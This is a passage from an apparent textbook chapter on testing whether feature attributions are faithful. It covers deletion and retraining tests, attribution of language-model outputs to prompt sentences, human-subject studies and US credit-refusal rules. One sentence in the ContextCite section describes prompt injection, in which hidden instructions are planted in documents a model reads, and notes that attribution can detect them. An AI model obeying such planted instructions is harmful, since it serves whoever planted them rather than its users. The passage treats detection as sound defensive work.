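The ranking that starts with x₂ scores best for the second model, because deleting x₂ immediately creates an impossible input. Among real cases, x₁ accounts for a difference of 4, and x₂ and x₃ together account for 3. Deleting x₂ and x₃ as a group removes the problem, since both models then give 7, 3 and 0.

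Removing pixels to test an attribution can lower a real network's accuracy mainly because the altered images are unnatural. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the classifier was trained on, rather than from missing information.

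A deletion score is hard to interpret without controls. At a minimum, a tester needs the curve for a random ranking, and a comparison with an untrained network is also useful. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested neural networks that plan vehicle routes. For one architecture, disturbing the top-ranked stop changed a trained network's decision only about 1.7 times as often as an untrained one's, so part of the good score came from the architecture. In the same study, gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had almost the same deletion scores but highlighted different groups of features, so explanations from methods that score well are not necessarily interchangeable.

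### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. The new networks have seen altered images in training, so the images' unfamiliarity alone no longer causes a large drop. The test takes a lot of computation because five new networks must be trained for each method and level of removal.

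On three image datasets, three common methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants that also average over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. But squaring the attributions alone lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring a single map changes the ranking only by ignoring signs, so these methods had failed partly because they ranked strongly negative pixels last.

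ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained network is a different model, which can use information that the original ignored. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are independent with equal variance, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the outcome and the model are both 3x₁ + x₃. The faithful ranking is x₁, x₃, x₂. Removing its top two features leaves x₂, from which a retrained model can still explain 90% of the variation in the outcome. The ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ is unfaithful because it puts x₂, which the model doesn't use, above x₃, which it does. Removing its top two features leaves x₃, which explains only 10%, so ROAR scores this ranking as better.

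Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is removed. They recommend testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. Such a drop can show that features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

Blurry maps also score better on ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023) smoothed attribution maps with a filter that used neither the model nor the image. This smoothing can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce other distortions in removal tests.

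The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are redundant, so removing a solid block destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random and 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same total size. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, according to Hooker and colleagues, appear to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside its ROAR score. Their experiments covered only images, so the bias may differ for text or tables.

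### Planted ground truth

A tester who builds the data or the model can know the right answer in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of right answer, the features that determine the outcome in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction. These can differ because a model may not learn the rule that generated its data. For example, if x₂ is a copy of x₁ and only x₁ generated the outcome, a trained model might still use only x₂.

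*XAI-Units* argues that synthetic data can reliably test an attribution only when the tester also builds the model by hand. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each experiment twice, first on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy samples. Any error in the first run must come from the explanation method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on data in which 15 of the 20 features are pure noise, and scores only the cases they classify correctly. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the network follows the intended rule.

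Attribution methods recover the truth much better on some tasks than on others. In the suppressor-variable images, LIME did little better than chance. Because a model may use only some of the informative pixels, Wilming and colleagues added a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses. The methods ranked similarly on this measure. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier test, using simulated data with five variables and known causes. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a rank correlation of 0.894 with the true order.

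In newer benchmarks, the tester can vary the correlation between features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses correlations of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 with the strength of interactions fixed, and separately varies the interactions among independent features, so the tester can tell whether correlation or interactions made a method do worse. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) arranges 50 features in ten groups of five, raises the correlation within groups from 0 to 0.95, and repeats each setting 50 times with new data.

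When features are strongly correlated, the method that scores best depends on which attributions the benchmark treats as correct. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), with standard normal features, the marginal Shapley values are (1, 0) at any correlation. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is half the correlation, which is 0.15, 0.30 and 0.425 at the three levels above. A benchmark that expects no credit for x₂, because the model does not use it, therefore penalises conditional values more as the correlation rises, while one that expects equal credit within a correlated group penalises marginal values instead.

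*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* measures how equally an attribution spreads credit within groups of features, but accepts that giving all the credit to one feature is legitimate if the model uses only that one. It also notes that DASH, the averaging method it tests, spreads credit within groups partly by design. DASH's advantage on this measure therefore shows that it works as intended, but doesn't show that it is more faithful to any one model.

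### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A tester can also plant a shortcut in the data to check whether attributions would expose a real one. For example, the tester could add a column to the loan data that matches the outcome in most training rows, retrain the model, and confirm that changing the column changes the predictions. If the column then gets a low attribution, the attribution method has failed.

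That test is easier than real debugging, because the tester knows which column to look at. In 2022, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim studied the harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal the artefacts to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for hard-to-see artefacts such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

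A shortcut based on background blur is hard to detect partly because an attribution map can show that the background mattered, but not that its sharpness did. For a fairer test, a colleague can plant the shortcut in one model and mix that model with clean ones, without telling the person who reads the attributions which is which. The clean models are essential because, without them, a reader who suspected every model would appear to detect every shortcut.

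### A proposed reliability index

Sengupta and colleagues propose the Explanation Reliability Index, which measures how little an attribution changes when its circumstances change slightly. It rests on four axioms:

- **Small perturbations:** slight noise in the input changes the attribution only slightly.
- **Redundancy:** as two features become duplicates, merging them leaves the explanation consistent.
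- **Smooth evolution:** as a change, such as an update to the model, shrinks to nothing, the score approaches 1.
- **Distributional robustness:** a small shift in the data changes the average attribution only slightly.

Each component of the index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the attributions before and after a change. A distance of 0 gives a score of 1, and a distance of 1 gives 0.5. Another component compares attributions at neighbouring points in a time series.

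Sengupta and colleagues conclude that widely used methods are often unreliable, particularly when features are redundant. Their results are hard to interpret, though. For input noise, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and permutation importance all scored about 0.50 on all three datasets in the main comparison, so the index barely distinguished them. The distances over time are stranger still:

| Method | Brain waves | Body movement | Electricity demand |
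|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0236 | 0.0034 | 0.9486 |
| SHAP | 0.0121 | 0.0114 | 0.8752 |
| Random attributions | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0061 |

Lower distances count as more reliable, so random attributions rank above both methods on every dataset. One reported distance for SHAP is −0.2885, although the definition doesn't allow negative distances. Sengupta and colleagues' own method, MCIR, has a distance of exactly zero throughout, which they say is set by construction rather than measured.

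The axioms can also conflict with faithfulness. When x₁ and x₂ are identical, retraining may change c in the model (1 − c)x₁ + cx₂ without changing any prediction on real data. The marginal Shapley values correctly change with c, but the index counts this as unreliability. The redundancy component has a similar problem. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 1, so a merged feature should get 2. The paper's main definition discards the second attribution instead of adding it to the first, so it compares 1 with 2.

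Sengupta and colleagues accept that reliability is not enough. They found that a constant explainer, which gets a perfect score, was useless for choosing features to predict with. Gradient times input was very useful for this but scored only 0.21 for stability over time. They suggest using the index with a test of usefulness. In its present form, the index is better used as a prompt to examine each kind of change separately than reported as a number.

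### A minimum set of tests

No single test is enough to show that an attribution is faithful, because one that reveals nothing about the model can do well on almost any of them. Random noise passes a randomisation check, a list that never changes is perfectly stable, and a blurred map does well on ROAR. Averaging the scores would hide these failures. The tests also measure different things. Deletion, for example, measures contribution rather than sensitivity.

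For a method that someone intends to rely on, a reasonable minimum is:

1. **A model with a known answer.** Write a simple function by hand, give it inputs with the same correlations as the real data, and check that the method returns the values its definition implies. This catches bugs and wrong settings.
2. **A randomisation check.** Randomise all the weights, or retrain on shuffled labels if the model is a set of decision trees. Compare signed rankings and the overlap of the top features over several random seeds. If little changes, try a task in which the right answer for a trained model differs from what a random one would highlight.
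3. **Deletion and insertion on the real model.** Remove strongly correlated features as a group, use at least two kinds of replacement value, and compare the curves with those for random rankings. For images, include an edge detector and random blocks. If the order of the methods depends on the replacement value, don't use the test to choose between them.
4. **A planted shortcut.** Use models with and without it, and keep the person who reads the attributions from knowing which is which. Report false alarms as well as misses.

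ROAR is worth the computation mainly for researchers who compare attribution methods across a whole dataset. A loan applicant can't use it to check whether her own explanation is right, because it tests retrained models, not the one used to reject her application.

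## Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

A bank might use a language model to answer customers' questions from its policy documents and want to know which sentence an answer came from. The model's features are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that it reads and writes. Tokens depend on each other much more than the columns of a loan table do, and they have no average value to represent "unknown". The output is also a sequence of tokens instead of a single score.

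### Choosing a passage and a unit

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. To get a single number to explain, the user selects a passage of the answer and adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, which gives the passage's *log-probability*. A probability of 90% corresponds to a log-probability of about −0.1, and 2% to about −3.9. Because the answer already exists, one run of the model on the prompt and answer together gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

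The attribution depends on which passage of the output is being explained. If the bank's assistant answers "The repayment holiday lasts three months", the customer's question largely determines the first few words, and the policy document determines the last two. An attribution for the whole sentence would mix these influences.

The user also has to choose what to remove from the prompt. Deleting "not" from "You do not need a guarantor" reverses the meaning, and deleting "need" makes the sentence ungrammatical. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that masking tokens is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Removing whole sentences usually leaves ordinary prose, although a later "it" may no longer refer to anything.

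Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deleting a token by averaging the answer's probability over every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by each token's probability in that context. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual probability and this average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 90% of the time, but does so 1% of the time when another country replaces "France". If "France" had a 10% chance of filling its position, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and "France" scores log(0.9/0.099) = 2.2. If earlier text about the Eiffel Tower raised that chance to 95%, the score would fall to 0.05. As with conditional Shapley values, a token that the context already implies gets little credit. Computing the average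 exactly takes one model run for every token in the vocabulary, which can mean more than 100,000 runs.

### Leaving out one sentence at a time

Suppose the bank's prompt contains three sentences and the question "How long is the repayment holiday?"

1. The repayment holiday lasts three months.
2. Customers can apply online.
3. Payments restart after three months.

The model answers "three months". The numbers in the table are invented.

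| Sentences removed | Probability of the answer | Log-probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | −0.10 | |
| 1 | 86% | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 90% | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 89% | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 3 | 2% | −3.90 | 3.80 |

*Leave-one-out*, which is occlusion applied to text, attributes to each sentence the drop caused by removing it alone. Removing sentences 1 and 3 together shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the document, but the single-sentence drops are only 0.05, 0 and 0.02, which makes the document seem almost irrelevant.

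Real documents quite often repeat facts in this way. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. For 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that the benchmark counted as correct. For questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly, the study masked first the official location and then every known copy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 86% correctly after the first mask and 31% after the second. For the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 94% and 53%. Each figure is based on only about 30 questions, but the gap between the two masks was at least 40 percentage points for all four models tested.

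Masking every copy of a fact in the prompt tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that it can't identify which copy the model used, because each copy alone would have been enough to produce the answer.

A model can also answer from facts it learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that this limits how much removing evidence from the prompt can change the output. Attributions near zero are then correct, since the prompt made little difference.

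### Fitting a sparse surrogate

For a document of 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 99 runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this with a surrogate model:

1. Remove each sentence with a probability of one half, run the model on what remains, and record the probability p of the original passage. Repeat this for several random selections.
2. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
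3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, using a lasso, which sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attributions.

This method is close to LIME without the kernel. In one example, 32 runs were enough to estimate weights for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but a lasso can if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this is typical of summaries and question answering.

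In the bank example, suppose sentence 2 never matters. Fitting the linear model without the lasso penalty to all eight combinations of sentences gives weights of 3.2, 0 and 2.9, so the repeated fact now gets credit. But a linear model can't represent "either sentence is enough", so it predicts that removing sentence 1 alone would cut the answer's probability to 61%, when the probability actually stays at 86%. Comparing the linear model's predictions with the results of new random removals would reveal the problem.

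ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should get a high score, and a reader who checks it can find the mistake. The method also helps detect *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

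*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) instead makes leave-one-out faster. It reuses the computation for the text before a removed sentence, which halves the work. It can also test whole paragraphs first and examine only the sentences in the most influential ones, or run a smaller model from the same family. Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters. The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's effect is roughly the sum of its sentences' effects. This assumption held well on a standard question-answering dataset, with a correlation of 0.97, but in the bank example the sum is 0.07 and the joint effect is 3.80. If the two copies were in different paragraphs, the paragraph test could discard both.

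### Shapley values for long prompts

Shapley values work better for the repeated fact. With the same assumption about sentence 2, sentences 1 and 3 get about 1.9 each and sentence 2 gets 0, which adds up to the full drop of 3.8. But the exact calculation takes 2^d runs for d sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore applies it to whole retrieved documents, and finds it feasible only for small numbers of documents.

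If ten sentences stated the same fact, each would get about a tenth of the 3.8 credit and might look unimportant. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this dilution as an advantage when the aim is to pay authors, because it rewards original material. It is a drawback for someone looking for evidence, and the simplest remedy is to group the copies.

An interaction index shows the repetition. The joint effect of sentences 1 and 3 is 3.80, but their separate effects are 3.78 and 3.75, so their interaction is 3.80 − 3.78 − 3.75 = −3.73. A large negative interaction means that the sentences can replace each other. *SPEX* (2025) searches for interactions in long prompts. In a prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as containing the answer. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs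 fewer model runs because it fits boosted trees to the sampled results and extracts the interactions from the trees.

*MaxShapley* (2025) splits an answer into key points and has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, instead of removing sources. The value of a set of sources is the sum of its highest ratings for each point, and the Shapley values of such a function are easy to calculate exactly. If two sources have ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 for a point, their Shapley values for that point are 0.5 and 0.4. But the ratings measure support for the answer, so a misread source that caused an error could get no credit.

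### Gradients and relevance propagation

Methods that work backwards through the network are much faster, but they need access to its internals. Each token enters the model as an *embedding*, a list of often thousands of numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each number, so a token's score has to combine these entries. Suppose the embedding is (1, 2) and the gradient is (2, −1). Adding the absolute values of the gradient's entries gives 3, a measure of sensitivity. Gradient times input gives 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, an estimate of the token's contribution relative to an embedding of zeros. Integrated Gradients also works on embeddings, but most points on its path don't correspond to any token.

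Relevance propagation needs new rules for *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. Transformers move information between tokens through *attention*, in which each token's new representation is a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so the method has to divide relevance between two quantities that the network multiplies. A version called AttnLRP gives half to each, while another called CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the vectors.

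*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication gives results that depend on how a program groups the multiplications. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. The Shapley values with a zero baseline are 8 each for either grouping.

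In experiments with the language model BERT on film reviews, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion tests. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for repetitive text, so this result doesn't settle which version is more faithful. Both take a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements attention-aware relevance propagation as a modified form of gradient times input.

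### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are convenient as attributions because the model already computes them. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that they often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on how "explanation" is defined and tested.

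Attention weights can misrank tokens because they leave out the vectors they multiply. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their vectors would add 0.1 and 5 to the answer's score at full weight. Their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with less attention contributes more. *Attention rollout*, which multiplies the weights through all the layers, also leaves out the vectors.

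Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. A user would therefore have to check attention's reliability separately for each model.

### The cost in model runs

| Method | Runs to explain one passage |
|---|---|
| Attention | 1 forward |
| Gradients, relevance propagation | 1 forward and 1 backward |
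| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step, often 16 or more steps |
| Leave-one-out | 1 forward per sentence, plus 1 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward in the published tests |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d forward for d sentences |
| MaxShapley | 1 call per source and key point, or fewer in batches |

Methods that remove text have a compensating advantage for long answers. Each run of the model gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the same runs can explain every passage. Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each passage.

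### Comparisons from 2026

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, then did the same with all the other tokens. The table shows the second result minus the first, over a range of token counts, and higher values are better.

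| Method | Factual sentences (Known 1000) | Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

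The last method, the paper's own, carries a vector for the correct token back through the network, using one forward and one backward pass. It beat average attention slightly on SQuAD and by a wide margin on the other two tasks, especially film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Average attention beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks, which is evidence against dismissing attention altogether. However, all-zero embeddings are unlike anything in ordinary text, and the comparison did not include ContextCite or leave-one-out.

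### How retained text biases a score

Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled from 0 to 1, and measure how much of the model's original output is preserved. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests favour methods that give high attributions overall. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random attributions scored 0.132 (higher is better) and kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.089 and kept only 18.

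Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 keep 53% of the tokens on average. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.9, which keep 70% on average and preserve the order.

With this correction, random scores came last on both models tested, averaging 0.427 and 0.365 over five datasets, while the best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467. In a companion test that removes tokens in proportion to their attributions, random scores still beat attention on one model (0.779 to 0.768) and gradient times input on the other (0.499 to 0.493). Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored highest in this test on both models. On the model where its lead was larger, attention would have had a higher average without one dataset of yes-or-no questions.

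The bias also affects other published rankings. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method beats nine others, including ContextCite and Integrated Gradients, based partly on the uncorrected measures. It also tests the methods on 2,000 paragraphs that combine an irrelevant story with a science passage containing the answer. The score is the attribution on the science passage minus the attribution on the story, after scaling the total to 1. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score shouldn't exceed 1, yet the paper reports scores of 4.25 to 5.10.

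### Internal features and agreement between methods

Attribution methods can also be applied to a model's internal features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They trained small classifiers (*probes*) to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then explained the probes with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

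They then changed 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. For a neural-network probe, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects. Most of the correlations with measured effects were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

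Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods can't replace testing by intervention. Their clearest example is a linear probe, on which the three methods agreed perfectly but had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effects. The methods' formulas coincide for a linear model, so they would have agreed whatever GPT-2 did with the features.

The experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2's output. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use when choosing between the two words, SHAP's attributions can be accurate for the probe and still fail this test.

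The researchers also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the affected features from others fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so finding no important feature doesn't prove that nothing changed.

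A fairer way to test an attribution method is to measure an intervention's effect on the same output that the method explains. Jantsch and colleagues did this for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the units that compute its attention weights, on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They compared their scores with those from *activation patching*, which overwrites one component's activity and measures the change in the output. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads that had a real effect. It was only 0.39 over all the heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

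## Reporting attributions and relying on them

An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness without helping anyone make a better decision. People have to read it, combine it with what they already know and act on it, so measuring whether it helps requires an experiment with people.

### Eight Shapley variants and 37 reviewers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran an experiment with 37 participants, who reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on payment fraud, consumer credit, home equity credit, income and risk in pregnancy. Each participant saw a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a few sentences based on them. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

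The explanations came from eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in removed features. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to cases without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces removed features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
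| Feature means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Rows similar to the case (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

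No variant reliably improved accuracy, but some made people more confident. If half the decisions made without an explanation reached a given level of confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. The abstract's claim that explanations consistently increased confidence is too strong, because the increase was clearest for conditional values, counterfactual values and the mean baseline, while uniform and marginal values had little effect.

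The study doesn't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range would correspond to being right 73% to 85% of the time with one. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, so the results are weaker evidence about experts.

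The rise in confidence is more worrying because many of the explanations were inaccurate. A neural network estimated the Shapley values. The conditional variant raised confidence most but was one of the least accurately computed, and its top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run only 63% of the time.

Standard quality measures did not identify the explanations that people found useful. Better scores for deletion, insertion or stability were not associated with greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when an attribution concentrated on a few features. These measures can still help a developer find faults, but they cannot replace a trial with users.

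### Where explanations helped

Attributions have improved decisions in some settings. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked Siemens factory workers to inspect 200 images of electronic products each. Some workers saw only a model's quality score, and others also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Balanced accuracy, which weights faultless and defective products equally, averaged 88.6% without the heatmap and 96.3% with it. Workers with heatmaps took no longer and overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others.

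The same team tested 113 radiologists on chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% in the group without them to 83.8% in the group with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. They still did better overall because they followed more of its correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%), but following a model more readily helps only if the model is right often enough.

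One likely reason for the success at Siemens is that workers could check the explanation. A heatmap marks a spot on the product, which they can compare with a picture of a faultless product. Someone who reads that a customer's age raised a fraud score can't check in the same way whether it should have.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also suggests that an explanation has to give people information they lack. It reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations helped people recognise deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that people had not already worked out. The paper recommends running a pilot study without explanations to find out what information users lack.

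How well attributions work may also depend on the user's expertise. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a study of reoffending predictions in which feature contributions worked well for people with some knowledge of the subject. It also cites a study of income predictions in which feature-based explanations tended to make people rely more on the model when it was wrong.

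Explanations improve people's performance only slightly on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles and found that adding an explanation to a model's prediction improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people without one. For feature attributions alone, the gain was 0.11. Studies with a high risk of bias found a gain of 0.28, while those with a low risk found 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The Siemens result is therefore a poor guide to what a new system will achieve.

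### How often researchers test explanations on people

Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, according to a widely reported count from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people. A news article from the laboratory gives the number as 126 instead of 128.

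The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract used only those words. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved users. They also note that even a tenfold error in their search would bring the share to only 7%.

Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable. That is not enough, because people can find an explanation clear without making better decisions, as the fraud study shows.

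### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

Some organisations must explain their decisions, whether or not explanations lead to better decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the text quoted on BankersOnline, telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough.

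The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the rule. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets these conditions for lenders that use a scoring system:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
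- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary allows various methods for selecting the reasons and describes two. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One averages over applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other over all applicants. When a score is a plain sum, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the background data.

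The choice of group can change the order of the reasons. In the loan example, the applicant scored −1.0 and the passing mark was 0. Suppose the two groups have the following averages:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Debt | −0.50 | −0.70 | none | −0.75 | none |
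| Missed payments | −1.50 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 1.35 |

Missed payments rank first in one comparison, and income ranks first in the other. She gets the same information either way if the lender lists both factors, but different information if it lists only the top one.

For a lender required to describe the factors actually scored, marginal values are more suitable than conditional values, which can credit a feature the model never uses. Occlusion can miss a feature the model does use. If an applicant has both a default and a bankruptcy, and either alone would lower the score as much as both together, occlusion gives each record zero, and the lender could omit a principal reason.

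The duty remains, although the CFPB withdrew two circulars on 12 May 2025, a 2022 one on refusals based on complex algorithms and a 2023 one on the use of sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing a circular does not change the regulation. The CFPB also amended Regulation B from 21 July 2026. The changes listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, remove the test for disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special-purpose credit programmes, but none of them concerns this duty.

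### The right to an explanation in the European Union

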